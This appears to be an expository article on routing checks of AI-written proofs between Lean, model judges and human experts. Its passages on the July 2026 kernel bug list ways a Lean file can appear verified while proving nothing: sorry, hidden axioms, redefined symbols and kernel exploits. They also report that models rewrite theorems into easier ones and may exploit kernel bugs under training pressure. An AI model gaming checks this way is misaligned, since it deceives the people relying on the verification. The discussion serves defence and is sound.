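# Routing Verification Questions Between Formal Checkers, Model Judges and Human Experts

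## Verification questions and the three kinds of verifier

Verifying an AI output means finding out whether it is correct. The output may be a mathematical proof, a piece of code, a factual answer or a whole research paper. The three kinds of verifier are programs that apply fixed rules, AI models that judge another system's output, and human experts. Each works well for some claims and badly for others, and an hour of an expert's time is much harder to get than another run of a program. Anyone who checks AI outputs in bulk must therefore decide which verifier to use for each question and when to pass a doubtful answer to a more resource-intensive one. The methods for deciding come from several fields, including proof checking, the statistics of classifiers that can abstain, and experiments on people who review a machine's verdicts.

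### One paper, six questions

Suppose someone gives an AI system an open problem in number theory and gets back a thirty-page paper and a file of code. According to the abstract, a certain equation has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The written proof handles odd exponents directly and uses a theorem attributed to a 1987 article for even ones. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check step by step.

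"Is the paper right?" is too coarse a question for any verifier to answer well. It breaks up into smaller ones, each about a single claim and each with a yes or a no for an answer. These are verification questions, and the paper raises at least six:

- Does the formal proof check, in the sense that Lean accepts it?
- Does the formal statement (the theorem as it stands in the Lean file) match the theorem in the abstract? This match is called statement fidelity.
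- Is the written proof sound?
- Is the cited fact true: does the 1987 article exist, and does it contain that theorem?
- Is the result new?
- Does it matter?

A yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. The Lean file might prove the theorem for even exponents only, in which case Lean would accept the proof but the abstract's claim would still lack one. The Lean proof might be complete while the separate thirty-page prose proof skips a case. Or both proofs might be correct and match the abstract's claim, but someone had already published the theorem in 1962. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the first two questions, explaining that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone intended.

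In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) graded results from OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 AI-written papers, with separate entries for formalization, originality and significance. The same result can rate well on one entry and poorly on another. For a theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, they recorded a formal proof, a significance of "Unprecedented if true", and an originality of "nothing much", with a question mark.

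### What each verifier takes in and returns

A formal checker is a program that decides by fixed rules. Lean's checker takes a formal statement, a purported proof, and the definitions and earlier theorems on which both depend, and returns "accepted" or "not accepted". Simpler programs that compare a numerical answer with the known one, or look for a quoted sentence in the cited article, are also formal checkers. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, explains that acceptance establishes only that the formal statement follows from the declared logic, axioms and dependencies. Other evidence is needed to determine whether the statement captures the intended problem and whether the result is new.

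"Not accepted" carries much less information. It means that the proof in the file failed, perhaps because of a missing case or a typing slip, and the claim may still be true. A long, fruitless search for a proof doesn't show that a claim is false either. Jiang and colleagues recall two classical reasons. In first-order logic, a standard language for mathematical statements, a method called resolution will eventually find a proof of any valid formula if the search is fair, but it may run forever on a formula that is not valid. However long it has run without finding a proof, the formula may still be valid. And by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal theory that has a computable list of axioms and is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. To show that the number theory paper's claim is false, somebody has to prove the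 opposite, for instance by producing a solution to the equation. In some restricted languages, a solver can establish that the answer is no. For example, a SAT solver, given enough time, decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula of propositional logic.

Running a formal checker takes computer time, which is a significant obstacle only for huge files. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines of Lean. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, a mathematician describes running out of memory while trying to compile the proof, then succeeding on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory lent by Anthropic. Writing the file used to be the greater burden, and for landmark theorems it took experts a great deal of labour, but AI systems now write such files too.

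A model judge is an AI model that gives a verdict on another output. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines a bare form that takes in a problem and a candidate solution and returns "reject" or "pass", perhaps with reasons. Unlike Lean's checker, it may return different verdicts on the same text on different runs. Researchers use this variation by asking many times and treating the share of rejections as a score; Nie and colleagues drew 64 judgments per solution for one of their measurements. A single verdict typically takes seconds or minutes and costs only the price of the computing, so 64 verdicts cost about 64 times as much. A judge will also answer all six questions about the number theory paper, which is convenient but can mislead, because a verdict on novelty looks just like a verdict on a line of algebra even though it may be much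 less reliable.

A human expert reads the same paper, draws on what they already know or look up, and returns a reasoned opinion. Often that opinion does not fit a yes or a no. For example, the gap on page 12 may be real but easy to repair, or the theorem may be correct but follow in two lines from a known one. A careful reading of thirty pages of new mathematics can take days or weeks. Money is a poor measure of this effort because most reviewers of research papers are unpaid. Much of the reviewing falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, as Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, and they are short of time. No mathematician can personally check every result that new work needs, so they have long saved time by relying on papers by authors they know or in journals they trust, as Simons Foundation's *From Trust to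 Verification* (2026) describes.

An expert's opinion may also come partly from a language model. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a survey of reviewers at ICML, a large machine learning conference, after an experiment that barred some of them from using language models. Of the respondents under the ban, 22.5% reported using one anyway.

### False acceptance, false rejection and the base rate

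A verifier's error is either a false acceptance, which passes a wrong claim, or a false rejection, which refuses a correct one. Suppose a model judge answers "is the written proof sound?" for 1,000 AI-written papers, and experts later settle every case. The judge gives each verdict a confidence score for how likely it is to be right. To keep the table small, the score is always either 95% or 80%. The counts in the table are invented.

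| Verdict and confidence | Sound proofs | Flawed proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, 95% | 650 | 10 | 660 |
| Accept, 80% | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Reject, 95% | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| Reject, 80% | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of claims reaching the verifier that are wrong, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The judge accepted 30 of the 200 flawed proofs, a false acceptance rate of 15%, and rejected 80 of the 800 sound ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. To decide how far to trust an acceptance, a user needs a different figure, the share of accepted proofs that are sound. Reading along the row for accepted proofs gives 720 of 750, or 96%.

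If the same judge, with the same error rates, checks 1,000 attempts at hard open problems of which only 40 are sound, it accepts 36 of the sound attempts and 144 of the 960 flawed ones. Only one in five of its 180 acceptances is correct. To bring that share back to 96%, the judge would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.16%, or one flawed proof in 640. Its rejections, however, are much more reliable than before, with 99.5% correct (816 of 820) compared with 68% in the first pile (170 of 250).

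Piles like the second occur in practice. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model had posted results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it was given, so if a judge had read one attempt at each problem, at most about one in eleven attempts would have been successful.

In general, let p be the share of claims that are right, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. The share of acceptances that are right is then

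p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a].

Nie and colleagues use the reciprocal, 1 + (1 − p)a / [p(1 − r)]. If an expert reads everything the judge accepts, this is the number of papers the expert must read for each sound one found. It is 1.04 for the first pile and 5 for the second. They also warn against rating a verifier by its accuracy where sound claims are rare. On the second pile, the judge in the table would find 36 of the 40 sound proofs and be right 85% of the time, while a judge that rejected everything would find none and be right 96% of the time.

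This arithmetic assumes that error rates stay the same when the set of answers being checked changes, but they may not. Flaws in an attempted solution to a research problem can be much harder to detect than flaws in an answer to an exercise, in which case a larger share of the accepted answers will be wrong than the formula predicts.

### Confidence, calibration and coverage

Calibration is how closely a verifier's confidence matches the rate at which its verdicts are correct. At 95% confidence, the judge in the table gave 800 verdicts and got 760 right, or 95%. That 95% accuracy is an average of its acceptances, which were right 98% of the time, and its rejections, which were right only 79% of the time. At 80% confidence, the judge gave 200 verdicts and got 130 right, or 65%, so it was overconfident at that level. Calibration also depends on the base rate. Among the attempts at open problems,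 where 40 in 1,000 proofs are sound, only about 40% of the acceptances at 95% confidence would be correct.

A confidence score is useful mainly because it lets a verifier decline questions it is unsure about. If the judge keeps only the verdicts it gives with 95% confidence and an expert takes the other 200 papers, the judge's coverage, the share of questions it answers itself, is 80%. Its error rate on those answers is 5% (40 in 800), compared with 11% if it answers everything, and it passes 10 flawed proofs instead of 30. The best cut-off depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how many papers the expert can review.

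### Cascades, routers and panels

Passing those 200 papers to the expert creates a cascade, in which a cheap verifier answers first and passes on the questions it is unsure of. Each verifier, or group of similar verifiers, is a tier, and passing a question to a more expensive tier is called escalation. A cascade pays for the cheap verifier to read every paper, including those it fails to settle. It also misses errors that the cheap verifier makes confidently, so the expert never sees the 10 flawed proofs that the judge accepted with 95% confidence.

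A router is a rule that chooses the verifier for a question, possibly before any verifier has looked at it. For the number theory paper, it might send the Lean file straight to the formal checker and the question of novelty straight to a number theorist. This skips the model judge where its reading would have been wasted. But a router that acts this early can use only surface features of the question, such as its type, field or length, whereas a cascade decides whether to escalate based on a verifier's attempt at an answer.

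In a panel, every verifier votes on the same question, and a rule combines the votes into one verdict. Nie and colleagues describe a pessimistic rule, which rejects a claim if any verifier does, and an optimistic rule, which rejects it only if they all do. The pessimistic rule lowers false acceptances but raises false rejections, and the optimistic rule does the reverse. Panels can also be made of formal checkers. Lean comes with a tool called comparator that can run a proof through several independently written kernels (the core programs that do the checking) and accepts it only if they all do. Because every member has to check every question, panels are practical with kernels but too expensive with human experts.

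Working systems mix these designs. In July 2026 the editors of Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal, began an experiment in which every submission receives one AI review, limited to soundness, alongside the usual human reviews. The AI and human reviewers together form something like a panel on soundness, though the editors do not simply count votes. A fixed routing rule leaves the remaining questions to people.

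### Why the problem became pressing in 2026

When people wrote their own papers, the work of writing limited how many needed checking. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes how that limit broke down at arXiv, the repository where many researchers post papers before peer review. Submissions there rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv tightened its limits on submitters to relieve its volunteer moderators, but it still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Production had also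 become cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing behind each result in OpenAI's release cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. The number of reviewers was harder to increase. In 2026 ICML had 17,000 reviewers for more than 24,000 papers, which would mean over four reviews each if every paper received three. The AI conference AAAI did triple its committee, to 28,000 people for nearly 29,000 submissions, but that figure does not show how much time each member can spend on careful review.

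Authors had also become a less dependable check on their own papers. The STOC committee worries that people can now generate papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area, and it requires a video in which an author explains the work. For ten submissions already headed for rejection without review, an editor-in-chief of TMLR invited the authors to discuss their papers, and most could not answer basic or technical questions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026 with three further results, calls the company's own manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

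## What a formal checker settles and what it leaves open

About 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with some Lean code, according to Xena's post on claims that a proof "is checked in Lean". Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. A formal proof that Lean accepts is very unlikely to contain such an error, but a reader still has to find out which theorem the code proves and what it assumes.

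### How the kernel checks a proof

Lean is based on type theory, in which every expression has a type. For example, the number 5 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) traces types to Bertrand Russell, who introduced them in 1903 so that paradoxical objects, such as the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, would be syntax errors.

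Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, does this. In *Riemann con leche*, an account of writing a checker, Lean developer Breitner (2026) mentions the kernel's main operations: inferring an expression's type, simplifying an expression by computation, and testing whether two expressions are equal by computation.

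Suppose the statement is 5 < 6, and the proof applies a library theorem, "n < n + 1 for every natural number n", to the number 5. The kernel then goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the library theorem, which it has already checked, and finds that it applies to any natural number.
2. It infers the type of 5, which is "natural number", so the theorem applies.
3. It puts 5 in place of n and infers that the whole expression proves 5 < 5 + 1.
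4. It compares this with the statement, 5 < 6. The two look different, so it reduces 5 + 1 to 6, finds that they match, and accepts.

If the proof had applied the theorem to 4, step 3 would have given 4 < 5, and the kernel would have rejected the proof. Some proofs need only computation. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* uses 1 + 1 = 2 as its simplest example. The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity. The kernel evaluates both sides and confirms they are identical.

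The proof of a deep theorem is a huge expression made of such pieces, and hardly anyone writes it out by hand. People instead write higher-level commands called tactics, which other parts of Lean turn into the expression. Even if those parts are buggy or malicious, a correct kernel will reject a faulty expression because it will have the wrong type. The result of the check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

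### What an acceptance guarantees

An accepted proof establishes its theorem only relative to the axioms it uses. Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when a mathematician wants to treat them as one, such as 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks a member from any type that has one.

Lean's logic could in principle be inconsistent, in which case it would prove everything. Hales answers this worry by citing a 1997 paper in which B. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with added axioms for some very large infinite sets. Someone who already trusts this extended set theory therefore has little extra reason to doubt Lean's logic.

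To get from "the kernel accepted this file" to "this theorem is correct", Xena's post puts four questions to a Lean project:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

When the post appeared on 12 November, at least one of the four questions was still unanswered for many of the OpenAI papers, although the post's author had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail.

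### Whether the statement is the right one

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's post gives a plausible attempt to state it in Lean:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not cⁿ. This is false in Lean because its natural numbers (ℕ) include zero. When a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed, and only a proof of it would fail. The statement needs to require that a, b and c are all positive. Ruling out only the case where all three are zero would not be enough, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

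This mistake would probably come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that is true but easier to prove than the original is more dangerous. Suppose someone adds the condition c < a. Then aⁿ is already larger than cⁿ, a few lines of Lean prove the theorem, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. Jones (2026) warned in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that language models rewrite questions into ones that are easier to prove, without showing that the two versions are equivalent.

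An automatic test can catch some bad statements. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translations of mathematical reasoning into formal language, first checks that a formal statement compiles. It then negates the statement and gives both versions to an AI prover, which gets two attempts. If the prover proves the negation, the benchmark counts the statement as invalid. The four numbers above are enough to prove the negation of the misstated Fermat theorem. The test would not flag the version with c < a, because that version is true.

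According to Xena's post, 290 theorems in OpenAI's release have Lean code, about 40% of the 722. For around 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove, with no restriction on dimension, Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but smaller result.

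Reading a formal statement also means reading the definitions it uses. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the Lean statement, which fits on one line: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Its definitions are in Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, where experts have vetted them. According to Hales, Mathlib contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

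Many theorems need definitions that Mathlib lacks. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom Math, an AI company, has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

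According to the post, the strongest evidence by far that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point. If the definitions had garbled one of the sporadic groups, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But an extra, spurious entry would leave "every finite simple group is on this list" true, so a proof would not reveal the error.

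Smaller projects have the same problem with much simpler mathematics. Artificial Wasteland is a website written by AI agents, and 26 Lean files support its claims of machine-checked results. The site's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit in which other agents asked Xena's questions about those files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The agents listed twenty more discrepancies to deal with later. Most were gaps between a definition in a file and the real thing the web page was about. Since the same kind of system wrote the claims and audited them, the audit may have missed other discrepancies.

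### Placeholders, hidden axioms and redefined symbols

A Lean file can also compile without proving its main theorem. An author can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and Lean will continue with a warning. An author can also declare any statement to be an axiom. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny files that all compile, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

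| What the file does | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Proves 2 + 2 = 4 honestly | Nothing to reveal |
| Declares 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | The list of axioms |
| Leaves the proof of 2 + 2 = 5 as `sorry` | The build warning and the list of axioms |
| Switches off the kernel's check, then "proves" 2 + 2 = 5 | Replaying the stored proof through a kernel |
| Proves 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only number is 0 | Reading the statement |
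| Redefines "+" so that it adds one too many | Reading the definitions |
| Defines "prime" so that 1 is prime | Reading the definition |

The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, and an unfinished proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`. This is more reliable than the blue double check marks that Lean's editor puts beside a proved theorem. The Lean Language Reference explains that the marks appear even if the theorem depends on another one whose proof is missing. Sonny's last three files have the wrong meaning, but their proofs are valid, so they pass every automatic check, including one by nanoda, a separately written kernel.

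Comparator, the Lean tool that can run a proof through several kernels, can catch the redefined plus sign if a trusted person writes the statement first. That person prepares a "challenge" file containing the theorem without a proof, and is responsible for stating the theorem correctly. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem and every definition it uses are identical to those in the challenge file, that the kernels accept the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference recommends this for any proof that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

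Whether code compiles can depend on the checker's version, so the version number should be reported with the result. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files had stopped compiling under the newest Lean release, though nobody had changed them.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

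*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains the cause. Users can define a new type by listing the ways to construct its members, and they can nest one such definition inside another. To handle the nesting, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If a parameter did not appear in any of the members' fields, the kernel omitted it from the auxiliary type and never checked it. An invalid expression in that position was enough to prove False, and any statement follows from False. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

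The file had also passed nanoda, which does not share the bug. But that version of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided that both programs are up to date. Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is more skeptical. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker detected an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, describes something close to such a case. An AI specialized in cybersecurity found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But these came from a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right about errors in proofs that people believed.

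AI models have made kernel bugs easier to find. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records another one, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and which was fixed three days before Kumar's file appeared. The worry is that a model under pressure to deliver a proof might find and use a bug without being asked. One of the two bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expects this because reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat and formal proof is an attractive area for training. Breitner, writing in December, had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless explicitly asked to.

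Lean's developers responded with kernels that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how AI models, supervised by Breitner, wrote a kernel called con-leche and proved that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. The kernel therefore cannot accept a proof of False, provided that set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. The proof addresses both coding mistakes in the kernel and doubts about Lean's logic.

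These defences were used to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Xena's questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had matched its theorem to Mathlib's statement, and several kernels had accepted the proof. According to Sutherland's log, nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64.

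### The argument that only the statement needs reading

If a machine can check a proof of that size in minutes, perhaps people should stop reading proofs. Brando Miranda, a researcher at Stanford, made this case in two blog posts. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, contrasts the short statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with its hundreds of pages of proof. A person would check the statement, and Lean everything else. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, gives the argument in steps:

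- **P1:** People use model judges on written proofs because no human can audit a long argument line by line. A formal argument needs no such audit.
- **P2:** Once there is a faithful formal statement, AI agents can write the formal proof. Getting the statement right is the bottleneck.
- **P3:** The kernel then settles whether the proof is valid. Model judges can all be confidently wrong together, but the kernel can't.
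- **P4:** No formal test can decide whether the statement is the theorem that somebody meant.
- **Conclusion:** Judgment is needed only for the statement, with its definitions and assumptions.

P2 looked bold in June but has held up well since. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns sphere packing, took people about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system wrote its much longer proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. However, more than half of OpenAI's papers had no Lean code, so P2 describes what is often possible but not yet usual for new AI-written papers.

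P3 was too strong. Five weeks after the June post, Kumar's file showed that a kernel can accept an invalid proof, and that a second kernel can accept the same one. But the file had to exploit two separate bugs, both of which now have fixes, and there are more kernels to get past than there were in July. A kernel is surely far less likely to make such an error on an ordinary proof than a model judge is to misread one.

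P4 is right, but it also creates the argument's main practical difficulty. Miranda says that checking a translation takes much less work than checking a proof, which is true of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. For the classification of finite simple groups, however, a person has to check 5,600 lines of specialized definitions, and apparently nobody has finished doing so. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, a tutorial by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor for colleagues who want to formalize their own papers, accordingly stresses learning to read Lean statements over learning to write Lean.

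P1 tacitly assumes that people check a proof only to find out whether the theorem is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but regards this belief as basically an appeal to authority. Mathematicians sharpen their intuition by trying to refute a claim and failing. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can't. A certificate from Lean gives the reader no such practice. Some readers also need to know whether the written proof itself is sound, because they want to learn from it or reuse a step.

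### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

A written proof may still be wrong even if an AI translates it into Lean and Lean accepts the result. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains why. The AI typically starts from a formal statement and a written proof, drafts a Lean proof, and revises it until Lean accepts it. If the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it, and no step in this process compares the draft with the written proof.

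A valid Lean proof can show that a theorem is true even when the argument the user wanted formalized is wrong. In one example, the theorem is that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A deliberately faulty proof factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which makes the result obvious. When a user gave ChatGPT the faulty proof and asked for that argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization instead.

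They found similar gaps in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The paper's argument involves an infinite sum whose terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, which is just enough for the sum to converge in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative and makes its estimate weaker. For a second estimate, on the fluid's pressure, the Lean proof uses a different argument and reaches a different bound, which involves an extra quantity.

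None of this casts doubt on the blow-up theorem. The Lean proof uses its own estimates, and Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They also don't claim that the paper's version of either estimate is false. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in other work can't cite the Lean proof for it, and has to check the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues call comparing the two texts by hand delicate and highly time-consuming, although ChatGPT reported the mismatch in just over three minutes when directed to each passage.

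They also make the theoretical claim that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. If they are right, no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. People can still compare an individual lemma with its Lean counterpart, because the claim only rules out a universal method.

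So "the formal theorem is proved" and "the formal text matches the prose" are separate findings. Hales's reasons for trusting Lean support the claim that the formal theorem is proved. Bastounis and colleagues do not dispute that claim, but they object to using it as evidence about the prose. Miranda's conclusion still holds for a reader who wants to know only whether the theorem is true, but checking whether the thirty-page paper is sound still requires reading it in full.

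One way to avoid a mismatch is to publish no prose proof. As Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge released a four-page note and the Lean source code, but no paper. This left no written argument that could be inconsistent with the code, or from which mathematicians could learn why the hypothesis is true.

### Verified software

Formal checkers can also prove that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what the program must do. The proof covers exactly what the specification contains. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, the proof doesn't cover how long the program takes or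 how much memory it uses.

The verified kernel con-leche has been proven to accept only files that have a model in set theory. The theorem does not guarantee that it accepts every valid proof. In November, the version that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined to process the Riemann hypothesis proof because it did not support one of the proof's type definitions. This was consistent with the theorem, and a newer version accepted the proof.

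Con-leche also depends on things nobody has proved. De Moura points out that there may be bugs in the compiler, which turns source code into an executable program, or in the runtime, the supporting code the program calls as it runs. To reduce this risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

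In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a blog post for the security company Trail of Bits, Ilunga (2026) describes one such bug in the Lean function that extracts part of a string. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The kernel was sound, but Ilunga used the bug to produce a screenshot showing Lean's blue check marks beside a nonsensical few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

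Most software is not written in Lean, so anyone who wants to verify it in Lean must first build a model of it. The specification must then match what people want, and the model must also match the code. Yamashita (2026), in *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, modelled the integer and bit arithmetic of Clojure, a programming language, and searched for counterexamples. For Clojure's collections, such as lists and maps, Yamashita used differential testing, which runs the same operations on two implementations and compares the results. These two checks and a third, on calls to Java code, found 17 bugs that Yamashita could not find in Clojure's public bug reports. A counterexample in a model is easy to confirm by running the real program on the same input. A proof about a model cannot be confirmed this way, and if the model contains an error, the proof may not apply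 to the real program.

In mid-2026, AI systems still had difficulty writing specifications. Miranda's June post describes VeriBench, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can produce a formal theorem covering everything the task requires. Miranda wrote that the answer at that time was "mostly no".

### Rules translated into logic

Checking whether something complies with a rule involves the same kind of translation. Imagine a company policy: "Staff may claim travel costs if a manager approved the trip and it was over 50 kilometres or overnight." To use a solver, one has to translate the policy into logic, and it has two readings. Either every trip needs approval, or overnight trips don't. Write A for approved, B for over 50 kilometres and C for overnight. The readings are then

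A and (B or C)

(A and B) or C.

A solver will apply either formula to any number of claims without a mistake. If the company meant that every trip needs approval and the translator chose the other formula, the solver will approve the wrong claims just as consistently. Given both formulas, however, a solver can help find the problem by working out that they differ exactly when A is false and C is true. Somebody can then ask the finance department whether it pays for overnight trips that no manager approved.

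*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) observes that earlier work commonly evaluates a formal translation by whether it compiles or whether a prover succeeds on it. Neither test would distinguish the two travel policies. The paper deals with rules that people wrote in ordinary language and that have no correct formal version to compare against. A round trip, in which a model translates the rule into logic and back into words, can expose a condition that was lost in translation. It is less likely to expose an ambiguity, since a model that misread "and" and "or" when translating into logic may write an equally ambiguous sentence when translating back. People also use model judges to compare the two versions, but these judges make errors too.

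The facts need translating too. Whether the manager approved the trip may depend on an email that reads "fine by me if the budget allows". The solver takes A as either true or false, so a person or another system has to read the email and decide which it is.

### Claims with no accepted formal statement

Some claims can't be translated into formal statements because nobody agrees on what those statements should be. For a formal checker to settle a claim, people have to accept the formal version as a fair statement of it, and that is harder than writing one down. So even if most of what people care about, including love, could be expressed mathematically in a sufficiently rich language, as Miranda's April post optimistically suggests, a checker may not be able to settle claims about it. The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is accepted because number theorists already agreed on the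 definitions and could compare them with the code.

"This result is new" has no formal definition. A program could check whether an identical theorem exists in Mathlib, but it would miss an older paper that states the result in different notation. There is also no formal definition of whether a theorem matters, which depends on what mathematicians will want to do with it, whether a proof explains anything, whether a summary is fair to its source, or whether a company took "reasonable care", a phrase that lawmakers often leave open on purpose. An empirical claim, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure, can be written as a precise formula about averages in two groups of patients. A formal checker can then verify the arithmetic that leads from the trial's data to its conclusion, but it can't establish that the nurses measured the blood pressure correctly or that the patients took the pills.

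## Where model judges are accurate and where they fail

Claims that no formal checker can settle can go to a model judge. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of claim. It also depends on the definition of accuracy, because many published figures measure only whether a judge agrees with people.

### Agreement with people and correctness

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on agreement and correctness. They measured agreement on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts chose the better of two chatbot answers. They measured correctness on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items from areas such as mathematics and coding, each labelled to show which answer is objectively correct.

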